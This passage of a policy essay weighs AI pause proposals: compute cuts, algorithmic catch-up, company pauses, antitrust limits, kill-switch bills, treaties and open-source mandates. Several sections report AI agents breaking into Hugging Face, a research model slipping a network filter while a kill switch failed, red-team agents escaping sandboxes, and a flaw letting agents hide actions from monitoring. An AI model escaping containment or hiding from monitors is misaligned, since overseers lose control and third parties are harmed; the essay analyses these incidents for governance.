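Suppose the three bodies withhold their signatures and the world loses 90% or 99% of its AI computing power. Every trained model would still exist, and developers would still know how to build new ones. The length of the delay would depend on what they could do with the remaining computing power.

### Running, training and experimenting

For models already in use, the cut limits how many copies can run at once. A company that ran a million AI agents could run 100,000 after a tenfold cut and 10,000 after a hundredfold one. Each agent would be as capable as before, unless the company also gave it less time to think. Buterin thinks that in an emergency where people are fighting a runaway AI, a 10- to 100-fold cut could easily decide who wins. This is plausible if the AI depends on running many copies, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.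 The cut would help less against a single agent that had already found a way to do great damage.

Developers could get around a cut more easily in training. Suppose a developer used 20% of its chips for its largest training run, which took three months. After a 90% cut, it could put half of its remaining chips on that run and let it last a year. With a quarter as many chips for four times as long, the run would use as much computing as before. The developer would have to turn away most of its customers, but it could finish the model before a two-year pause ended. After a 99% cut, using half of the remaining chips for a year would give the run only a tenth of its former computing. A pause meant to stop training therefore needs a cut much closer to 99% than to 90%.

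A smaller training run produces a weaker model, but the difference may be modest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale and found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Its central estimate is that a tenfold cut in compute would lower a new model's score by 0.39 points and a hundredfold cut by 0.77. The best models were improving by 0.55 points a year, so these losses equal about 8 and 17 months of progress. The estimate is based on only three families of Meta's Llama models, so it could be substantially wrong.

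Research experiments are the third use of computing power. Developers train many small models to test new methods, and with fewer experiments they would probably find better methods more slowly. AI agents increasingly help with this research, and they need computing power too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training, experiments and the running of AI researchers as separate bottlenecks, and a pause would tighten all three at once.

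### How soon better algorithms make up for the cut

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, developers need e times less computing each year to train an equally good model. They can make up for a cut by a factor of K after t years, where

t = ln K / ln e

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses an older estimate that efficiency triples each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, with a range from 1 to 50 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including training after the main run, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times.

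*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the averaging method.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset a tenfold cut | Time to offset a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
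| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 times (catch-up) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times (catch-up) | 7 months | 13 months |

The catch-up figures are uncertain. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that the results ranged from about 2 times a year to 30,000 times, depending on the level of ability. Later models may also score well partly because developers train them for the tests. The post's author settles on about 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Even the critic, though, predicted that matching a September 2025 model would take about one-thirteenth of the computing a year later.

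Catching up is easier than getting ahead, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The catch-up rows show how soon other developers could reproduce a model that existed when the pause began, which could matter a great deal if that model was the reason for the pause. If the computing needed to match the model falls 60-fold each year, a developer with a hundredth of the original computing could match it in 13 months. Withdrawing the model from public use would slow other developers, because they could no longer train on its answers.

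### Would efficiency keep improving?

The table assumes that researchers go on finding better methods at the same speed with far fewer experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that progress depends on experiments. In their main model,

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the computing spent on experiments, β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much progress depends on experiments. If λ were 0.5 (an invented figure), a tenfold cut in E would slow progress to about a third of its former rate. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would grow by about 40%, and developers would need at least 6.6 years to make up for the cut instead of 2.1.

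For a hundredfold cut, the same calculation gives 42 years, which is hard to believe because the main model leaves out researchers' own work, and people who can run fewer experiments will choose them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing equally, labour replaced it easily. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour could hardly replace it. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training, so their data cannot settle which assumption is right.

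*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect a slowdown. The team compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data both work better at larger scale, and together they account for 88% of the efficiency gains the team could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The team concludes that limits on computing may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers might also discard a good idea because it looks unimpressive in a small test.

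The largest of these experiments used about 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI points out that applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. A pause also wouldn't return developers to models that small. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cut would take developers back only 3.3 years, to a scale at which transformers were already far ahead. Developers would keep the gains from transformers, though they might struggle to find the next improvement of that kind.

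Barnett's evidence suggests that many improvements need little computing power. He listed 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop each. About half could have been developed with eight or fewer Nvidia H100 chips. The computing power used in experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so by 2028 a typical improvement might need around 1,000 H100s. Even then, a developer that started with a million of these chips would have 10,000 left after a 99% cut.

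These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so researchers used more computing power than the figures show, though they might have managed with less if it had been scarce. Counting advances also gives a small saving the same weight as a breakthrough. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important advances tend to depend on large amounts of computing power, while others help models of every size. It predicts that researchers short of computing power would concentrate on the second kind.

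Epoch AI argues that much progress also comes from better training data. Developers could keep paying experts to write and check examples during a pause, because this work takes almost no computing power. Efficiency would therefore keep improving, though probably more slowly than the table assumes. A 99% cut would probably hold back new frontier models for at least the two years Buterin wants, while a 90% cut might not.

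### When to start

Buterin would use the pause if there were warning signs that AI close to superintelligence was starting to do things that risked catastrophic damage. He does not specify the signs, but they might include a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control and resisting attempts to delete it, or independent testers finding that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Deaths would be the clearest sign, but they might come too late.

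People often disagree about what an incident means. Some would call the Hugging Face attack the kind of warning Buterin describes, while others would point out that the agents seemed to have a narrow aim. The three bodies would also have heard about the attack late if they had relied on OpenAI to tell them, so they would need their own testers with access to unreleased models.

A statistical alarm could supplement the testers. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In real data, it detected a near-doubling in speed in April 2024, and no catastrophe followed. An alarm like this might justify an urgent investigation, but it is too unreliable to justify stopping the world's AI chips.

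*AI pause the case for ASAP* lists the usual reasons for delaying a pause, though its author doubts them. Current models may not be dangerous yet, and better AI could help with safety research during a later pause. Governments may have only enough public support for a pause of a few months, and may not get another chance if they use it on a false alarm. The argument about safety research is weaker for a cut in computing than for a ban on training. Researchers who waited for the best AI assistants would lose up to 99% of the computing needed to run them, unless officials gave safety work priority.

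Waiting also makes the decision to stop harder. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* observes that a developer near the frontier must weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and will be tempted to believe that it can safely continue. By then AI might also have changed the economy so much that plans made years earlier no longer work. If a pause begins after a developer has trained a dangerous model, the model will still exist, and the world will have enough computing power to run it.

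An early pause deprives the public of up to two years of useful AI and may use up political support, while a late one may fail completely. If the catastrophe would be permanent, it makes sense to accept some false alarms. But after one or two, governments might take away the bodies' power to call another pause.

### When the pause ends

During a pause, researchers would continue to think of improvements that they could not test on a large scale, and most chips would sit idle. When the pause ended, developers could use the new ideas and the idle chips at the same time.

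Suppose computing power is cut tenfold for two years while efficiency keeps tripling each year. By the end, developers can do nine times as much with each unit of computing, which brings them back to 90% of their original capacity. When the idle chips restart, developers' capacity jumps tenfold, to nine times the original. If factories have kept making chips, so that the total has grown 2.5-fold a year, the jump is about 62-fold. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, that jump would raise the capability of new models by about 0.7 points, or 15 months of normal progress.

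The jump in AI ability after the limits on computing power end would be smaller if research had slowed or if chipmakers had cut production because nobody could use their chips. New models would also take months to train. But developers might pass quickly through levels of ability that they would otherwise have reached one at a time, with a chance to notice problems at each. A fixed end date would make this worse, because companies would know when to have their chips and plans ready.

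Governments could restore computing power gradually. If they let it grow by about 21% a month, it would take a year to return from 10% to its original level, and testers could examine new models along the way. Buterin's shared signature can only switch chips on or off, but the three bodies could approximate a gradual increase by signing for one week in five at first, then one in three, and so on. Training runs could handle the interruptions because they can restart from a saved copy, but a hospital that needed its AI every day would still need chips outside the scheme. A gradual release would also make the pause longer and more expensive, and developers would press the bodies to speed it up.

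### Would people use the time well?

Buterin says that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for this figure, and how much an emergency effort achieves surely depends on the task. More money and urgency will speed up work that people already know how to do, such as repairing known weaknesses in hospital computers or installing air filters. But nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe, so a government cannot simply order people to do it faster.

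Hanson argued in 2026 that we have little reason to expect dramatic gains soon in our ability to control AI. If he is right, a pause of a year or two would delay the benefits of AI without removing its main danger. He also fears the world authority that a pause might require.

One reply is that developers could become safer without any dramatic gains, because more time would let them apply the safety methods they already know and avoid careless mistakes made in haste. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring, for example, might have prevented the Hugging Face attack or caught it sooner, and neither needs a scientific breakthrough. The same reasoning could apply to any industry, but the case for slowing down is stronger in AI, where company leaders warn that their own product might take over the world.

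Another reply is that poor prospects for controlling AI are a strange reason to build it faster. This seems right, but it supports a much longer pause than the one Buterin proposes. If control requires a breakthrough that could be decades away, a two-year pause will probably end before anyone makes it. The case for a short pause is stronger if most of the danger comes from carelessness and weak defences, which people can reduce in that time.

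Some researchers doubt that safety work can continue without better models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that safety research and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so stopping one may hold back the other. This argument applies more strongly to research on abilities that no model has yet. During a pause, researchers could still study the many failures of existing models, but they would have to compete for computing power with companies trying to train new ones.

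Buterin accepts that the time gained will run out, because five years from now a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. A rough calculation supports this claim for training. A powerful laptop that performed 10^14 operations per second for a year would complete about 3 × 10^21, roughly 6,300 times fewer than GPT-4's training took. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after about five years the same laptop could train an equally good model in a year, even without faster chips. If efficiency only tripled each year, the wait would be about eight years. A pause would lengthen these waits by slowing research, but a control that covers only industrial chips would eventually no longer restrict the training of a model at GPT-4's level.

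## Pauses by company promise, court order and treaty

A company can stop training a model the same day it decides to, and a government can order it to stop. These pauses need no new hardware, whereas AI chips that need a weekly signature would take years to spread through the world's data centres. But the pauses work only if the developer complies and outsiders can tell whether it has.

### Promises that companies make to themselves

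Anthropic once promised to stop developing more powerful models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense for one company, since a rival that carried on would soon have an equally dangerous model. But if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to stop, and in a close race none would.

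Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining jobs one at a time. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pauses to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

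Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

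OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September. A research model had found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the internet, and the company's kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws.

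OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI was holding back until it met the company's safety standards.

These cases show that a leading developer will sometimes stop valuable work while its rivals carry on. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and each followed an escape. When the company announced the first, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, partly to prepare for similar progress elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company under such pressure may well pause again for a few weeks after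 an incident, but it is unlikely to stop for the year or two that Buterin has in mind.

OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause could end. A safety group inside the company may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this. Three weeks passed before the public learned that training had resumed, and people had only the company's assurance that it was safe.

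One of OpenAI's new rules works more like an automatic pause. If its monitoring system raises the highest alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the activity, even if it has done no damage. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, and a rival that skips it can use that computing for research.

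### Slowing down together

A careful company would face less competitive pressure if its rivals slowed down too. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

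Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as an employee, as American supervisors do inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI followed. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits. For example, a model that could break into software unaided at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further. Companies might also limit the computing used in training, or the use of AI to build better AI. Finally, undemocratic governments would join, with international inspections to check compliance.

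An agreement between AI companies to pause may be illegal in the United States. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release stronger models before July, their customers would have to wait, and none of the three could win customers from the others by releasing sooner. Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, an agreement between competitors that only restricts output is illegal whatever its effects. If the restriction is part of a wider, legitimate collaboration, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

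Concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the society's rule against engineers competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

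Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and that competitors are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

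These statements may not prove an agreement. The heads of the other companies publicly supported a proposal, and a company does not restrict anyone's output by letting evaluators into its own offices. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI did. But a successful antitrust claimant can recover three times the loss, so even a doubtful lawsuit gives companies a reason not to discuss their plans with each other.

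Antitrust lawyers disagree about what the companies may do. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have trapped themselves by asking to slow down, when they could have announced joint work on safety and let slower releases follow from it.

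Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a European case against carmakers that developed emissions technology together and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. They were fined about $1 billion. The precedent seems riskier for AI companies that agree to stop at a modest level of safety than for companies that slow down to become safer.

Officials have been sceptical of a special exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. Amodei's essay had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or keeping new competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026)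 calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern, and that the department may update its guidance. A possible model is a 2014 statement on sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance could let OpenAI warn its rivals about a new way for agents to escape, but it might not let the companies agree on when to train their next models. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

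Other critics object to letting AI companies set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investment makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would protect Anthropic from newer companies. Amodei's commercial interest makes the choice of evaluators important, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

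METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine notes that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm paid that much by the company it inspects may hesitate to recommend a pause.

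For now, companies can probably agree on safety tests but not on release dates. Each company is therefore unsure whether its rivals will also slow down, the problem the employees' letter described. A law could solve it, because companies that separately obey the same rule are not conspiring. Amodei considers regulating every American frontier developer the most effective method, since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

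In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this makes other companies race too.

### Orders from an agency or a judge

A government could also stop a model when its developer will not. On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the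 Director of National Intelligence.

The bill covers companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. According to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*, companies would also have to report serious failures, and the government could limit what a system can do before ordering a full shutdown.

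Homeland Security could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", which HuffPost Greece's *HΠΑ* defines as a model carrying out a dangerous action its developer did not intend. Lawyers could argue about whether this covers the incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software flaws, though not to attack Hugging Face. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the system "was directed to do something, and then did it".

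Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and fears that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), which quotes him, puts the maximum fine at $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. These fines may be too small. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a company of that size could defy an emergency order and lose less than a quarter of its revenue. The duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism is easier to defend, because OpenAI's kill switch failed in September.

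Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would instead need approval from a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Baker Botts, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model, so the draft would rule out the power that Lieu and Moran want to give Homeland Security.

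| | OpenAI's September pause | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | A research model reached the internet | A dangerous action that the developer did not intend | Near-term risk above the harm thresholds, from one of three causes |
| What stops | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Anything from some of a system's abilities to the whole system | A model's release or use |
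| Who reports problems | OpenAI | The developer | Outside evaluators registered with the department |

Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but discovering the danger and gathering evidence would probably take longer. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. None of the incidents that leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on the scale of the thresholds, so the department would have to persuade the judge with a forecast. Jurors would face the same difficulty estimating catastrophic risk under Weil's scheme.

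An agency that could act without a judge's approval could stop a model on strong suspicion and look for proof afterwards. It could also use a weak suspicion to punish a company the president disliked. Lawmakers could reduce both delay and abuse by letting the agency suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Neither the agency nor the judge could recall a model whose weights had already been released.

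### Halting new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a different kind of pause, a halt to building new data centres. Buterin replied in December 2025 that a prepared pause button would be more useful. The two differ mainly in speed. If the world's AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a worldwide construction halt that froze it for two years would leave it at 16% of the level it would have reached. Developers would still have all the computing power they started with, whereas a pause button that cut it by 90% would remove most of it within a week.

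A construction halt would therefore be of little use against an AI that was already out of control. Developers could also replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings, or build in another country if only the United States stopped.

A halt on building data centers has some advantages over a pause button. Officials can see a building site without inspecting any chips, and hospitals would keep the computing they already use. AI ability could also jump less when the halt ended, because developers would first have to build data centers for their new chips. The halt seems better suited to slowing AI over many years, and the pause button to an emergency.

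### The MIRI draft treaty

A country that pauses alone gives others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement would therefore begin with a council of the United States and China, then bring in as many other countries as possible by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by threatening sanctions.

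The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train, and about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. People could keep using existing models, such as those that read hospital scans.

Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. If an Nvidia H100 chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. That is a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier data centre, so inspectors would also have to look for much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips through the supply chain and searching for hidden ones using electricity records, whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then monitor the chips to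 see whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

Better algorithms would also make the limit less restrictive. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of about 2 × 10^26 with the original methods, which is ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. The council could lower the limit, but that would make enforcement even harder.

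The draft therefore also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. This may be its weakest part, because it is harder for inspectors to tell what a mathematician is working on at home than to count chips in a warehouse.

The pause would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would deprive people of useful AI, give up America's technological lead, and risk leaking secrets during inspections. It could hurt industry and financial markets and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.

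Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would probably find decades of delay much harder to justify. Amodei gives a personal reason to take the harm from delay seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the forecast *AI 2027*, released a less restrictive plan in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* presents its recommendation as a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

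MIRI's draft would stop AI from becoming more capable, whereas Plan A would let it keep improving, mainly through more computing power, while governments held back progress in algorithms. Plan A would also require researchers to make their ideas public. One commenter on the announcement says the plan's creators expect the treaty to collapse eventually, so they want safety research to get ahead before then.

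Another commenter thinks openness could defeat the purpose of the plan. If a researcher discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, anyone could read about it and try. The commenter would restrict AI research much as the United States has restricted military radar technology, with Chinese and American officials working in each other's laboratories. Secrecy would slow the spread of a dangerous idea, but both governments would still know it, and either could run a secret project that needed too little hardware for the other to notice. One of the plan's defenders replies that secrecy would also make it harder for the public and outside scientists to judge whether AI was safe.

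The danger of a sudden breakthrough depends partly on how much computing power research needs. One commenter defends Plan A by estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share, 88%, in the gains they could reconstruct. If this is right, a lone researcher is unlikely to make such a breakthrough. But the plan would leave the world with much more computing power than it has today, so any breakthrough could have a larger effect.

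Some commenters would therefore limit computing power instead of encouraging its growth. One thinks heavy restrictions could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving. That seems plausible only if a shortage of computing power greatly slows research. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, developers would need about four years to make up for a hundredfold cut in computing power.

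Plan A also presents a longer halt, called Plan S, as possibly even better. Commenters who support Plan S hope to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years, but disagree about how to use the time. One wants to raise human intelligence so that wiser people can decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A defender of Plan A replies that most people would be unlikely to receive such enhancements even within 60 years.

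Plan A and the MIRI draft both depend on the US and Chinese governments, which had reacted badly to a much milder proposal, Amodei's slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the slowdown an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

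Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign their agreement and suggest introducing it in stages. If a country outside the agreement continued to develop superintelligence despite sanctions, members would disrupt its work. Doing this to a country with nuclear weapons could lead to war.

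## Open-source mandates

Plan A would require AI companies to publish nearly all of their research while slowing them down. Other proposals would require them to share more, sometimes including the models themselves. Supporters hope this would stop a few companies, or the governments close to them, from keeping the most powerful AI to themselves.

### What companies could have to share

A developer can publish some parts of its work and keep the rest secret, so a mandate has to specify which parts it covers.

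| Material | What outsiders could do with it | Nearest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, test and alter the model | No major government appears to require private developers to publish them |
| Code | Check and reuse the training software | Swiss federal bodies must publish software they commission, with exceptions |
| Training data | Look for private or copyrighted material, or train another model | The EU and California require summaries, but not the data itself |
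| Research methods | Train a similar model with fewer experiments | Patent applicants must explain their inventions, but a company can choose secrecy instead of a patent |
| Safety results | Judge how carefully the developer tested the model | California requires the largest developers to publish summaries |

Existing law therefore gives the public some information about models but not the models themselves. Governments that favour openness mostly permit or encourage it. Meta released its Llama models by choice, and the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software from its product liability rules. China has gone further by making openness a national strategy. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) explains that Beijing chose open-source development to spread the cost of new technology, draw on foreign talent and gradually replace foreign code that Chinese users do not control. But the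 strategy does not legally require openness, so a Chinese company could still keep its next model closed.

### Ways to make companies share

A law could order developers to publish their models' weights. This would reach the companies that most want to keep secrets, but it might also discourage them from building models. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that then earns $100 million a month after running costs. If it must publish the weights on the first day, cloud companies can sell access to the same model without paying to train it, and the profit soon disappears. If the law allows a 12-month delay, the company earns $1.2 billion before publishing and recovers its training costs. With a six-month delay it earns only $600 million, so it might not train the model.

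A government could instead give grants or computing time only to developers that publish their models. A university would probably accept these terms, but a company as well funded as OpenAI could do without the support.

Software licences can also require developers to share their code. A copyleft licence lets anyone use a program on condition that they share whatever they build from it under the same terms, whereas a permissive licence lets a company keep its improvements secret. Buterin used to prefer permissive licences because he wanted as many people as possible to use his work, according to ForkLog, but he switched to copyleft in July 2025. The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025) reports that one reason was growing competition in the cryptocurrency industry, which made companies less likely to share their code voluntarily.

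His other main reason is economic. If a company with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead keeps growing. For example, if progress rises with resources to the power of 1.2 and two companies reinvest everything they make, a company that starts with twice its rival's resources will have 5.6 times its rival's resources after five rounds. If the leader has to share its technology, the rival can use the leader's advances too. The leader would still have more money and computing power, so sharing would slow the growth of its lead but might not stop it.

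According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, Buterin sees copyleft as a more neutral way to spread technology than government mandates such as the EU's rule that phones must charge through USB-C. Under copyleft, no official has to choose a technology, and a company that dislikes the terms can write its own program.

His essay is mainly about software and cryptocurrency, and copyleft would be harder to apply to AI. Under the most common copyleft licence, a company has to share its changes only if it distributes the program, so it can run an altered version on its own servers and keep the changes secret. Most closed AI companies already sell access to models that run on servers they control. Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, propose a licence that would extend the sharing condition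 from training data to any AI model trained on it. Developers could avoid the licence by leaving the licensed data out, and they could ignore it if courts decide that they may train on published work without permission. Shanklin and colleagues accept that their licence would need other regulation alongside it, because people can misuse open models directly.

In his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", Buterin suggested a stronger measure. Governments could tax products according to how proprietary they are, and exempt companies that share their technology. If the tax were 10% of revenue, a company earning $10 billion from a closed model would owe $1 billion, so it would publish the model only if doing so cost less than that. It would probably publish last year's model and pay the tax on its best one. Unlike a direct duty to publish, the tax would let a company keep a dangerous model closed,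 but the company would still owe the tax on it.

Buterin also wants to pay people to publish. He has worked on quadratic funding, which adds money from a common fund to people's donations. In its basic form, a project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets a total of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

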